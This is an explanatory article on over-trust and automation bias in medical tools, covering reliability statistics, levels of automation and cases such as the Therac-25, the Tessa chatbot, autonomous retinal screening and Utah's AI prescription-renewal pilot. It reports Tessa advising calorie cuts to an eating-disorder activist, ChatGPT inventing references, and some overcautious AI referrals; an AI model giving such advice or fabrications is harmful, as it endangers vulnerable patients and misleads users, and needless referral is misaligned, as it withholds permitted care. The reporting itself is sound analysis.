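# Over-trust in automated tools in health care: how it arises and how to prevent it

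## What it means to trust a medical machine too much

Over-trust in an automated medical tool means trusting it more than its reliability at the task warrants. It can affect a nurse listening for an alarm, a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked, or a patient asking a chatbot about a rash. Psychologists and engineers developed most of the vocabulary for it by studying cockpits, ships and factory control rooms.

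Imagine a hospital ward where each patient wears a sensor that records pulse and blood oxygen, and an alarm sounds at the nurses' station when either goes out of range. Before the ward had sensors, the night nurses walked round every four hours, counted each patient's breaths and spoke briefly to anyone awake. In its first month, the alarm alerted the nurses early to problems in two patients. By the third month, they had stopped walking round unless it sounded. One night a man recovering from bowel surgery became confused and began to breathe fast, but his pulse and oxygen stayed just inside their limits, so the alarm didn't sound and nobody saw him until breakfast.

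The alarm worked as designed, but the nurses had come to treat it as a replacement for their rounds. Replacing rounds is harder than what the alarm was built to do, and nobody on the ward had ever decided to use it for that.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that a tool will do its job correctly. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's output, such as following it or skipping their own check. The nurses trusted the alarm when they believed that its silence meant the patient was safe, and they relied on it when they stayed at the desk.

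In *Trust in Automation*, a review that later work still builds on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes what they intend to do, but they act on the intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine and still leave it switched off because setting it up takes too long.

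The opposite mismatch, in which people report little trust in an automated system but rely on it anyway, is more worrying for a hospital. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe this pattern, particularly under heavy workload. Skitka, in *Automation*, reported to NASA on a simulated flying task in which students underestimated a monitoring aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but still relied on it enough to miss more of the unannounced events than students who had no aid. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this reliance, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from recent experiments that trust scores do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately.

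Drnec and colleagues use "reliance" only for accepting a machine's silence as a sign that all is well, and call acting on an alarm "compliance". Both are reliance in the broader sense, but different failures reduce them. If an alarm often misses trouble, people go back to watching for themselves, and if it often sounds for nothing, they spend time verifying it before they act. The nurses on the imaginary ward relied on silence, which doesn't prompt anyone to check whether the machine is right.

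Some also dispute whether "trust" is the right word for machines. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) discuss the view that only a party who can make and break commitments deserves the word, since an algorithm, like a bridge, can fail but cannot betray anyone. They settle on a less demanding definition, in which trusting an algorithm means relying on it while checking it less. Under this definition, teaching doctors to trust an output, even in a calibrated way, means teaching them to stop validating it, so Hanhart and Zohar would rather teach calibrated reliance. Their worry about checking is sound, but defining trust as an expectation is more useful for deciding what to hand to a tool, because one can compare an expectation with a measured error rate.

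### Too much trust, too little, and calibrated trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting or underusing it. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a nurse's mistake with a tool may stem partly from the decision to buy it.

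Lee and See give examples of each failure from industry. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See link these behaviours to trust. Over-trust, which is trust that exceeds what the system can do, leads to misuse. Under-trust, which they call "distrust", is trust lower than the tool's reliability warrants, and it leads people to ignore correct output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) maps misuse and disuse onto what AI researchers now call over-reliance and under-reliance, and finds that definitions from several disciplines agree that people seldom over-rely on purpose.

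Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's reliability in each case. A doctor who accepts every suggestion from a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will do well on average without having judged anything, and all five errors will reach patients. Raees and Papangelis therefore count reliance as appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That standard is demanding, and the evidence on who meets it comes mostly from people unlike hospital staff, since 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

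Clinicians can trust automated tools too much or too little. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or a related bias, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. Other studies found clinicians dismissing alerts, or losing trust sharply after seeing the tool make errors, even when its performance was still within the expected range. Frightening staff away from a good tool is therefore not a solution to over-trust, because patients lose the benefit of whatever the tool would have caught.

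### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Skitka defines two kinds of error that result. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's directive without verifying it or despite contrary signs from other sources. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose because the software proposed it has made this error. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it, as the nurses did when they left the confused man alone until breakfast. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds in an experiment with prescribing alerts.

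Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine, typically one that has seldom failed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when an AI model rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. Complacency differs from automation bias, which is a failure to weigh evidence, but the two occur together in practice because a person who has stopped monitoring has nothing to compare with the machine's output. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often adopt these tools to reduce mental effort, but careful review takes some of that effort, so people who want to spare themselves effort have a reason to review less carefully.

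### How to say how reliable a tool is

Judging whether people trust a tool too much requires knowing how reliable it is, and a single percentage cannot fully describe reliability. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are deteriorating, and an alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It would correctly flag 8 of the 10 deteriorating patients and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90, so its positive predictive value would be 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

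| | Deteriorating | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Alarm stays silent | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The alarm flags 8 of the 10 deteriorating patients, which is its sensitivity, and clears 81 of the 90 stable ones, which is its specificity. Only 8 of its 17 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 47%, so a nurse who runs to the bedside finds nothing wrong more than half the time. Of the 83 patients who trigger no alarm, 81 are stable, but a round might have found the two who are deteriorating. Overall accuracy does not reflect these differences, since a broken alarm that never sounded would be right about 90 of these 100 patients and would find none of the sick ones.

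Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the same alarm is used where only 10 patients in 1,000 are deteriorating, it still flags 8 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 stable patients, so only 8 of its 107 alarms, or about 7%, are correct. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to designers choosing a trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is, after which people stop heeding the alarms. In hospitals this is called alert fatigue, which *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* links to frequent, unspecific alerts and low trust.

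*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic performance, gives figures from two trials. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, software that reads photographs of the retina without a specialist had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity for diabetic eye disease. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, reading with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for the standard reading by two people, and specificity was 98.5% for both. The eye figures describe software alone, while the breast figures describe people and software together, and a buyer who confuses the two may have the wrong expectations of a tool's performance. As Hanhart and Zohar argue, strong performance across a test population does not establish that the software has classified the next patient correctly.

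### The tools now in use

Today's tools differ in how much they leave to a person. Image readers mark or grade X-rays, scans and retinal photographs. Most pass their findings to a clinician, but some retinal readers issue a referral decision without a doctor looking at the picture. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than 1,400 AI devices since 1995, including 331 in 2025, and most are for radiology, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Risk scores turn a patient's records into a number, such as the likelihood of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, answer questions and draft documents. Clinicians use them to write notes and messages or to suggest diagnoses. With tools like these, AHRQ observes, the clinician's role shifts from making the decision to reviewing what the AI produced.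 Patients also use language models directly, as chatbots, often with no clinician to review the answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

### Why over-trust depends on the job

A tool's reliability is specific to a task. The retinal software's 87.2% sensitivity applies only to finding diabetic eye disease in people with diabetes. If a clinic took a clear result to mean a healthy eye, it would also be relying on the software to rule out glaucoma, which that figure does not measure.

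A tool can therefore improve while over-trust in it gets worse. For every 100 patients on the ward, the alarm in the table misses 2 who are deteriorating. If the nurses' rounds find three out of four of the patients it misses, one patient in every 200 goes unnoticed. The hospital might then buy a better alarm, with a sensitivity of 90%, and cancel the rounds because the new alarm is so good. That alarm would miss only 1 patient in 100, half as many as before, but nobody else would be looking for that patient, so twice as many patients would go unnoticed.

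The evidence on real tools also varies by task. Sánchez's review found that AI improved clinicians' performance at bounded detection tasks, such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy. For open-ended diagnosis, it found only one randomized trial, which used written cases and GPT-4, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. One trial of an old model is too little evidence to judge current models, but it does show that a model can diagnose written cases well without much improving doctors' diagnoses of them.

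Language models make it especially easy to lose sight of the job a machine is trusted to do, because one system will attempt almost anything. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these systems' capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that seem simpler. People therefore cannot safely assume that a chatbot that handled a hard question will handle an easier one. Lee and See had already argued that trust should attach to a machine's particular functions rather than to the whole machine, but their machines had modes and switches that marked where one function ended and another began, whereas a chatbot has a single text box. Zhou and colleagues point out that people may use the same system to explain a test report and to seek advice about medication. A patient who found the explanation clear and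 correct can type the medication question directly below it.

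## Stating exactly what the tool is being made responsible for

In the opening example, nobody on the ward had written down what the alarm was for. A tool is responsible for the whole job that people hand to it, including catching any errors that nobody else is in a position to catch.

### Writing down the job

A description of the job should fit on a page and answer five questions. Once the nurses had stopped walking round, the honest answers for the ward alarm would have been these:

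| Question | Answer for the ward alarm |
|---|---|
| What information does the tool receive? | Pulse and blood oxygen, but nothing about breathing rate or confusion |
| What does it produce? | A sound when either reading leaves its range, and otherwise silence |
| Who acts on the output? | The nurse at the station |
| How much time do they have? | Minutes after a sound; silence gives them no reason to act |
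| Which errors would nobody else catch? | Any decline that leaves both readings in range, until breakfast |

The supplier can answer the first two questions, but only the ward can answer the last, because the answer depends on the ward's staff and routines. The ward can do this by listing the ways the tool can be wrong and naming who would notice each error, how, and by when. If only the patient would notice an error, the ward is relying on the tool alone to avoid it.

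### Levels of automation

Calling a task "automated" doesn't specify which parts of it a machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage.

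They use a scale of ten levels for the deciding stage. At the lowest level, the person does everything. On the next few levels, the computer lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At the middle levels, it carries out its choice if the person approves, or unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Above that, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the top level it acts without regard to the person.

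Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore judge a design first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The ward alarm shows why that order makes sense. The nurses stopped gathering their own information even though the alarm's level of automation never changed, so an assessment based only on that level would have missed the change in their behavior.

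The stages also depend on one another. A doctor may have full power to approve or reject a recommendation, but if software gathered the patient's history and left out an allergy, the doctor cannot find the allergy by reading that history more carefully.

### One image reader in four jobs

Suppose a screening programme photographs the retinas of 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have eye disease that needs referral. Its software finds 87 of those 100 and misses 13. Suppose also that a trained grader who looked carefully at those 13 people's photographs would find the disease in 9.

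If the software is an adviser, the grader sees its result beside each picture and then decides. A grader who still looks carefully finds 9 of the 13 that the software missed, while one who accepts every clear result finds none. If the software is a second reader, the grader records a verdict before seeing the software's result, and a specialist settles any disagreement. The software's misses then go unnoticed only when the grader misses them too.

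When the software is used as a filter, it screens out the pictures it classes as normal and passes the rest to the grader. When it is the sole reader, its result goes straight to the patient, who is either referred or told to come back in a year.

| Job | Who else looks at a picture the software cleared | Missed cases that go unnoticed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A grader who has seen the software's opinion | 4 to 13 |
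| Second reader | A grader who has not seen it | 4 |
| Filter | Nobody | 13 |
| Sole reader | Nobody | 13 |

When the software is used as a filter, a person still makes the final decision on every referral, but they see only the pictures the software flagged. They can therefore correct its false alarms but none of its misses. They may also dismiss some of the 87 real cases it flagged, and more disease would then be missed than if the software worked alone. A person can remain responsible for missed disease only if they also see some of the pictures the software cleared.

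### How a job grows without a decision

Suppose the programme adopts the software as an adviser, and a year later is screening twice as many people with the same graders, so each grader has half as long per picture. The graders have found that they nearly always agree with the software, so they concentrate on the flagged pictures and click through the rest. The software is now being used as a filter, and the number of unnoticed cases has risen from 4 towards 13. The written policy has not changed, and a new test of the software would still show that it finds 87 cases in 100.

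Staff cuts have the same effect as rising demand. Vendors can also expand a tool's job by changing the product. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool after adoption without the scrutiny the tool received at the start, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A hospital can guard against both by answering the five questions again whenever staffing, patient numbers, the software or the backup arrangements change.

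### The Therac-25: software without its backup

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. The machine could treat with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target on a turntable. If the strong beam fired while the target was out of place, it struck the patient directly.

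On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL left those safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software, part of which it had adapted from its older machines. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993, found that AECL's safety analysis had not considered software errors. A physicist in Chicago later discovered that the Therac-20 had one of the same errors, but its interlocks had stopped the beam and the only damage was blown fuses. The Therac-20's good record was therefore achieved with interlocks backing up the software, and was poor evidence for trusting software alone.

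At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within seconds. The software did not fully register the correction. The machine overdosed the patient, but the screen showed an unexplained "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low. The operator was used to minor faults that paused treatment and so pressed the key to continue, which gave the patient a second overdose. He died five months later. AECL's engineers told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient, but less than a month after the first accident, it overdosed another patient there in the same way.

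The operator could not see the turntable, and the display showed a false dose. After AECL removed the interlocks, no person or device was in a position to catch this error before it reached the patient. Carelessness by the operator would therefore not explain most of what went wrong. The later repairs included new hardware safeguards that did not depend on the software.

### Tessa: a prevention course beside a closing helpline

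Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered on its website. Researchers had designed it to help prevent eating disorders by leading people through a short course on body image, using replies written in advance. In a randomized trial of about 700 women at risk, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The trial was decent evidence that Tessa worked as a prevention course, but not that it could help someone who was already ill or in crisis.

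People in that position could contact NEDA's helpline, where a handful of paid staff and up to 200 volunteers heard from nearly 70,000 people in a year. In March 2023, days after the helpline's staff voted to unionize, NEDA told them it would close the service. It cited the growing number of crisis contacts and its legal risk, and said Tessa was not a replacement. But even if NEDA didn't mean the chatbot to replace the helpline, visitors in distress would soon find a chatbot on the site and no helpline.

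At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its answers. Tessa had recommended that she eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, weigh herself weekly and measure her body fat with calipers. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down within days, before the helpline was due to close.

Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had also expanded Tessa's job by adding generative AI, which composes new replies, to a system designed to give only prepared ones. NEDA said it had not approved the change, and Cass said its contract allowed the change. Either way, the trial had tested a different chatbot from the one Maxwell used.

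### Autonomous retinal screening: a narrow job

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the retinal software whose trial results appeared earlier. It was the first medical AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It does the sole reader's job, the most demanding of the four above, but its makers and the FDA kept that job narrow.

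Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild diabetic eye disease, it advises referral; if not, it advises another screening in 12 months. It rejects pictures that are too poor to read. The authorization covered adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. It excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, who need an examination whatever the software finds. The trial behind the authorization closely matched the intended use, because it took place in primary care clinics with staff who were new to retinal photography.

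About 13 in every 100 people with the disease would get a negative result, and no person would look at their pictures. Their main protection is the next year's screening, which is often soon enough because the disease usually develops slowly. The FDA excluded pregnant patients because the disease can advance quickly in pregnancy. The remaining risk is easier to accept because many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination at all. A clinic that skipped the yearly repeat would be using the software outside these limits.

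### The Utah pilot: renewing prescriptions

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions. The system is made by Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

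The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed even though it is titled a draft, sets out the terms. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient whether the drug is working and whether they have had side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness or laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The original list of 192 drugs ranges from vitamins to blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.

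Physicians check less as the pilot advances. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. On the ladder described above, the system moves from acting with approval to acting before review, and then to acting mostly without review. For at least 90% of renewals in the last phase, the pharmacist, who knows that an AI system issued the renewal, would be the main person left to catch an error.

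#### A dispute about what the job is

Doctronic's proposal presents renewals as repetitive administrative work, which clinicians often do without contact with the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagreed, writing in April that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and asked the state to suspend the pilot.

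The agreement supports the board on this point, because the questions the system must ask amount to a clinical assessment. Doctronic's stronger argument is that many patients get no such assessment now. The two sides disagree about whether the system should match what doctors ought to do or what they usually do, and the answer determines which results would count as good enough.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies most strongly to the last phase. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

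#### What the first results cover

The state published results for the first five months. Based on TechTarget's figures, the system recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 6. Physicians considered about 9 of the 28 referrals overcautious.

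Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician looked at the renewals the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. That figure is bound to be higher than the 91% agreement with the first reviewer, because a second opinion could only add approvals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with one another.

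The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. A more serious limit is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence about whether the system gathers the right information than about how well it decides. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, two doctors and the software could all agree on the same unsafe renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), where it considered whether to require access to the patient's health record. The state's later slides list improved rules on records and the removal of one drug.

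The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit. Because physicians approved every renewal, this safety record reflects both the system and its reviewers, much as the Therac-20's reflected both its software and its interlocks.

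#### Pass marks and growth

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that companies are defining their own benchmarks, deploying first and promising to study performance later. The Doctronic agreement lists what to measure, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no score that the system must reach before physicians step back. In a sister pilot run by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce does require minimum scores of more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both, if the two pilots count agreement in the same way. Doctronic's proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

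The tool's responsibilities may already be growing. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, but Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic hoped to add drugs to the list and could adjust the system to approve more requests. It also reported that the company would check 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires a physician to review every case in that phase. If that is now the plan, physicians would review renewals for about 100 of those 1,000 patients instead of all of them.

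In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, for first acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne system, from Nolla Health, will pass through three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). All three pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). Utah made these decisions openly, which did not happen with Tessa. But a renewal relies on a diagnosis that a clinician has already made, and a first prescription does not, so good results with renewals would not show whether the acne system can diagnose patients, which is its hardest task.

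## Finding out what people expect of a new tool, and why they expect too much

Once a hospital has written down what a tool is meant to do, it can ask future users how well they expect the tool to do it. The best time to ask is before anyone has tried the tool, when their answers can only come from advertising, reputation and guesswork.

The software in the retinal screening programme described above finds 87 of every 100 people who have eye disease. Before installing it, the manager could ask each grader how many of those 100 they expect it to find. A grader who answers 98 expects 2 missed cases instead of 13, so they have little reason to look hard at the pictures the software clears. The manager could also ask how many of every 100 people the software flags will have the disease. If its specificity were 90.7%, the same as the real retinal software's, the answer would be about 51, probably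 lower than most graders would guess. If the graders also explain where their numbers came from, the manager will know what to correct.

Asking people whether they trust the tool is less useful. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an experiment in which 80 people judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, with advice from an automated aid. For half of them, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 pictures, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. They rated their trust in the aid every ten pictures, and the ratings stayed flat in both groups. How often they switched to the aid's answer followed its accuracy, but only weakly.

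### Trust before the first use

Initial trust is the trust people have in a tool they know about but have not used. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust in fully automated driving system*, measured it by asking 206 Japanese drivers about fully self-driving cars, which nobody could yet buy. The drivers rated nine car makers and the self-driving system each might one day sell. Drivers who trusted a maker more also trusted its imagined system more, with a correlation of 0.65. Some of that link may reflect how people fill in questionnaires, since the same drivers gave both ratings. Even so, their ratings of the systems differed by brand, although they had used none of them. Hospital staff who have used a company's scanners for years may likewise trust its new image-reading software before seeing any test of it.

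Cui and his co-authors draw on Lee and See to explain this. A measured error rate is direct evidence of a tool's reliability, but interpreting it takes effort. Judging the tool by its brand, a rumour or the look of its screen takes much less effort, because people can place it in a category they already know.

People also tend to start with a favourable view of automation in general, called the positivity bias. Its extreme form is the perfect-automation belief, the assumption that machines do not make mistakes. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, point out that people usually watch a new colleague for a while before trusting them, but assume that a machine's designers meant it to help and, having seen no errors, that it makes none. Everyday experience encourages this belief, because a pocket calculator that adds two numbers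 correctly will add any other two correctly. But software that learned from examples can be right about one patient and wrong about another who seems similar.

### Marketing, demonstrations, exam scores and fluent writing

Companies have an obvious reason to raise expectations, and one way to do so is to call a product "AI". Researchers compared the marketing of 119 devices with their FDA clearance documents and found discrepancies for about one device in five. News coverage also raises expectations. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* cites a headline that AI "outdoes radiologists" at identifying hip fractures. It also reports that radiologists feel pressure to use and promote technology that population-level studies have not yet shown to work.

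Many comparisons of this kind come from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a set of stored images. In RSNA's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening*, Constance Lehman, a professor of radiology at Harvard, points out that researchers deliberately include a much higher proportion of cancers in these sets than ordinary screening would. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half the mammograms in a study show cancer, 90% of the tool's alarms will be correct. In a screening programme where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, only about 4% of its alarms will be correct.

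A demonstration is weaker evidence still, because the vendor chooses the cases. Software that is wrong about one patient in five has an 11% chance of getting ten random cases right, but it will get all ten right if the salesperson tried cases beforehand and kept the ones that worked. Buyers can avoid this problem by bringing their own cases, including some that their staff found difficult.

Exam scores also need careful interpretation. Language models have been passing versions of the US medical licensing exam since 2023, and newer ones score far above the pass mark. But an exam question supplies the necessary facts and a list of possible answers, whereas a real patient may leave out an important fact that the doctor has to know to ask for. Human candidates also spend years treating patients under supervision, so a pass is better evidence of clinical ability in a doctor than in a model with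 the same score.

A language model's fluent writing can raise people's expectations of it. A person who explains a diagnosis clearly and without hesitation often knows the subject, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Lucas and her co-authors give the example of ChatGPT, whose users trusted its output although it sometimes invented references. They suggest people may have trusted it so quickly because they stood to gain so much from it. A doctor who is two hours behind on paperwork has a similar motive to trust a model's notes.

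### What FDA clearance establishes

The usual route to FDA clearance does not require a trial on patients, although clearance sounds like proof that a device works. The route is called 510(k), after a section of the US law on food, drugs and cosmetics. The manufacturer picks a device that is already legally on the market, called the predicate, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe or effective. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device.

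Nearly all AI devices in the United States have taken this route. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers can satisfy the rules by citing older devices that had no AI (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, 2026). IDx-DR took a different route, meant for new types of device, after the clinic trial described earlier. Many other AI devices have no such trial on record. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reports of a clinical performance study for only 505 of 903 AI devices, or 56%.

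Clearance is still useful to a buyer because it specifies what the device is for and means that FDA staff have examined the maker's evidence, which may include tests on stored images. But buyers usually cannot learn from it how often the device will be wrong about their own patients. Some tools reach patients without clearance, as the sepsis score in Epic's hospital records software did.

The quality of the review also depends on staffing. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and two former employees told Reuters that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

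### Why early use rarely corrects expectations

A few weeks of use rarely provide enough cases for people to learn a tool's true error rate. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and each error is independent of the others. The chance that it gets any one case right is 0.95, so the chance that it gets 30 in a row right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The table shows what different users of this tool would see.

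| Errors in a user's first 30 cases | Share of users | Error rate the user would infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% |
| One | 34% | 3% |
| Two | 26% | 7% |
| Three or more | 19% | 10% or more |

About a fifth of users would see the tool make no errors, and nearly as many would see it err at least twice as often as it really does. Two colleagues could disagree about whether the tool is any good even if both report their own experience accurately.

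A longer run of correct cases can also lead a doctor to overestimate a tool's reliability. A tool with an error rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of getting 50 cases in a row right, so after 50 correct cases, the true error rate could still be nearly 6% by the usual 95% standard. Dividing 3 by the number of cases without an error gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, so it takes about 300 correct cases in a row to rule out an error rate above 1%.

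These calculations assume that users notice every error. If they notice only half, the chance of seeing none in 30 cases rises from 21% to 47%. Some errors are impossible to notice at the time. For example, a tumour that software missed may not be found until a year later, perhaps at another hospital. A hospital can learn much more by pooling its cases. If 40 clinicians use the tool on 30 patients each, it will make about 60 errors in 1,200 cases, enough to estimate its error rate fairly well. But someone has to compare the tool's results with what later happened to the patients.

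First impressions of a tool can last even when its errors are visible. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which experienced computer-game players used deliberately poor algorithms. Players who had heard good things about the algorithms beforehand, or nothing at all, trusted them too much at first and took a long time to stop doing so.

### What recalls show about new AI devices

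Recalls are one source of evidence on how often new devices have faults. In a recall, the manufacturer corrects a device, which for software may mean updating it, or removes it from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall records up to November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). They counted an event each time a recall covered a device, so some devices appear several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

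Of the 182 events, 43.4% took place within 12 months of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. That figure probably exaggerates how much of the risk comes early, because many AI devices are too new to have had later recalls. The share of devices that remained free of recalls is a better guide, since its calculation allows for differences in follow-up. It was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk of a first recall does seem to be highest in the first year, when about 3.4% of devices had one, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

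Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee's team suggests that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that public companies sell more units, which gives more users the chance to find a fault.

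*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices that Windecker's team had examined. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorization.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
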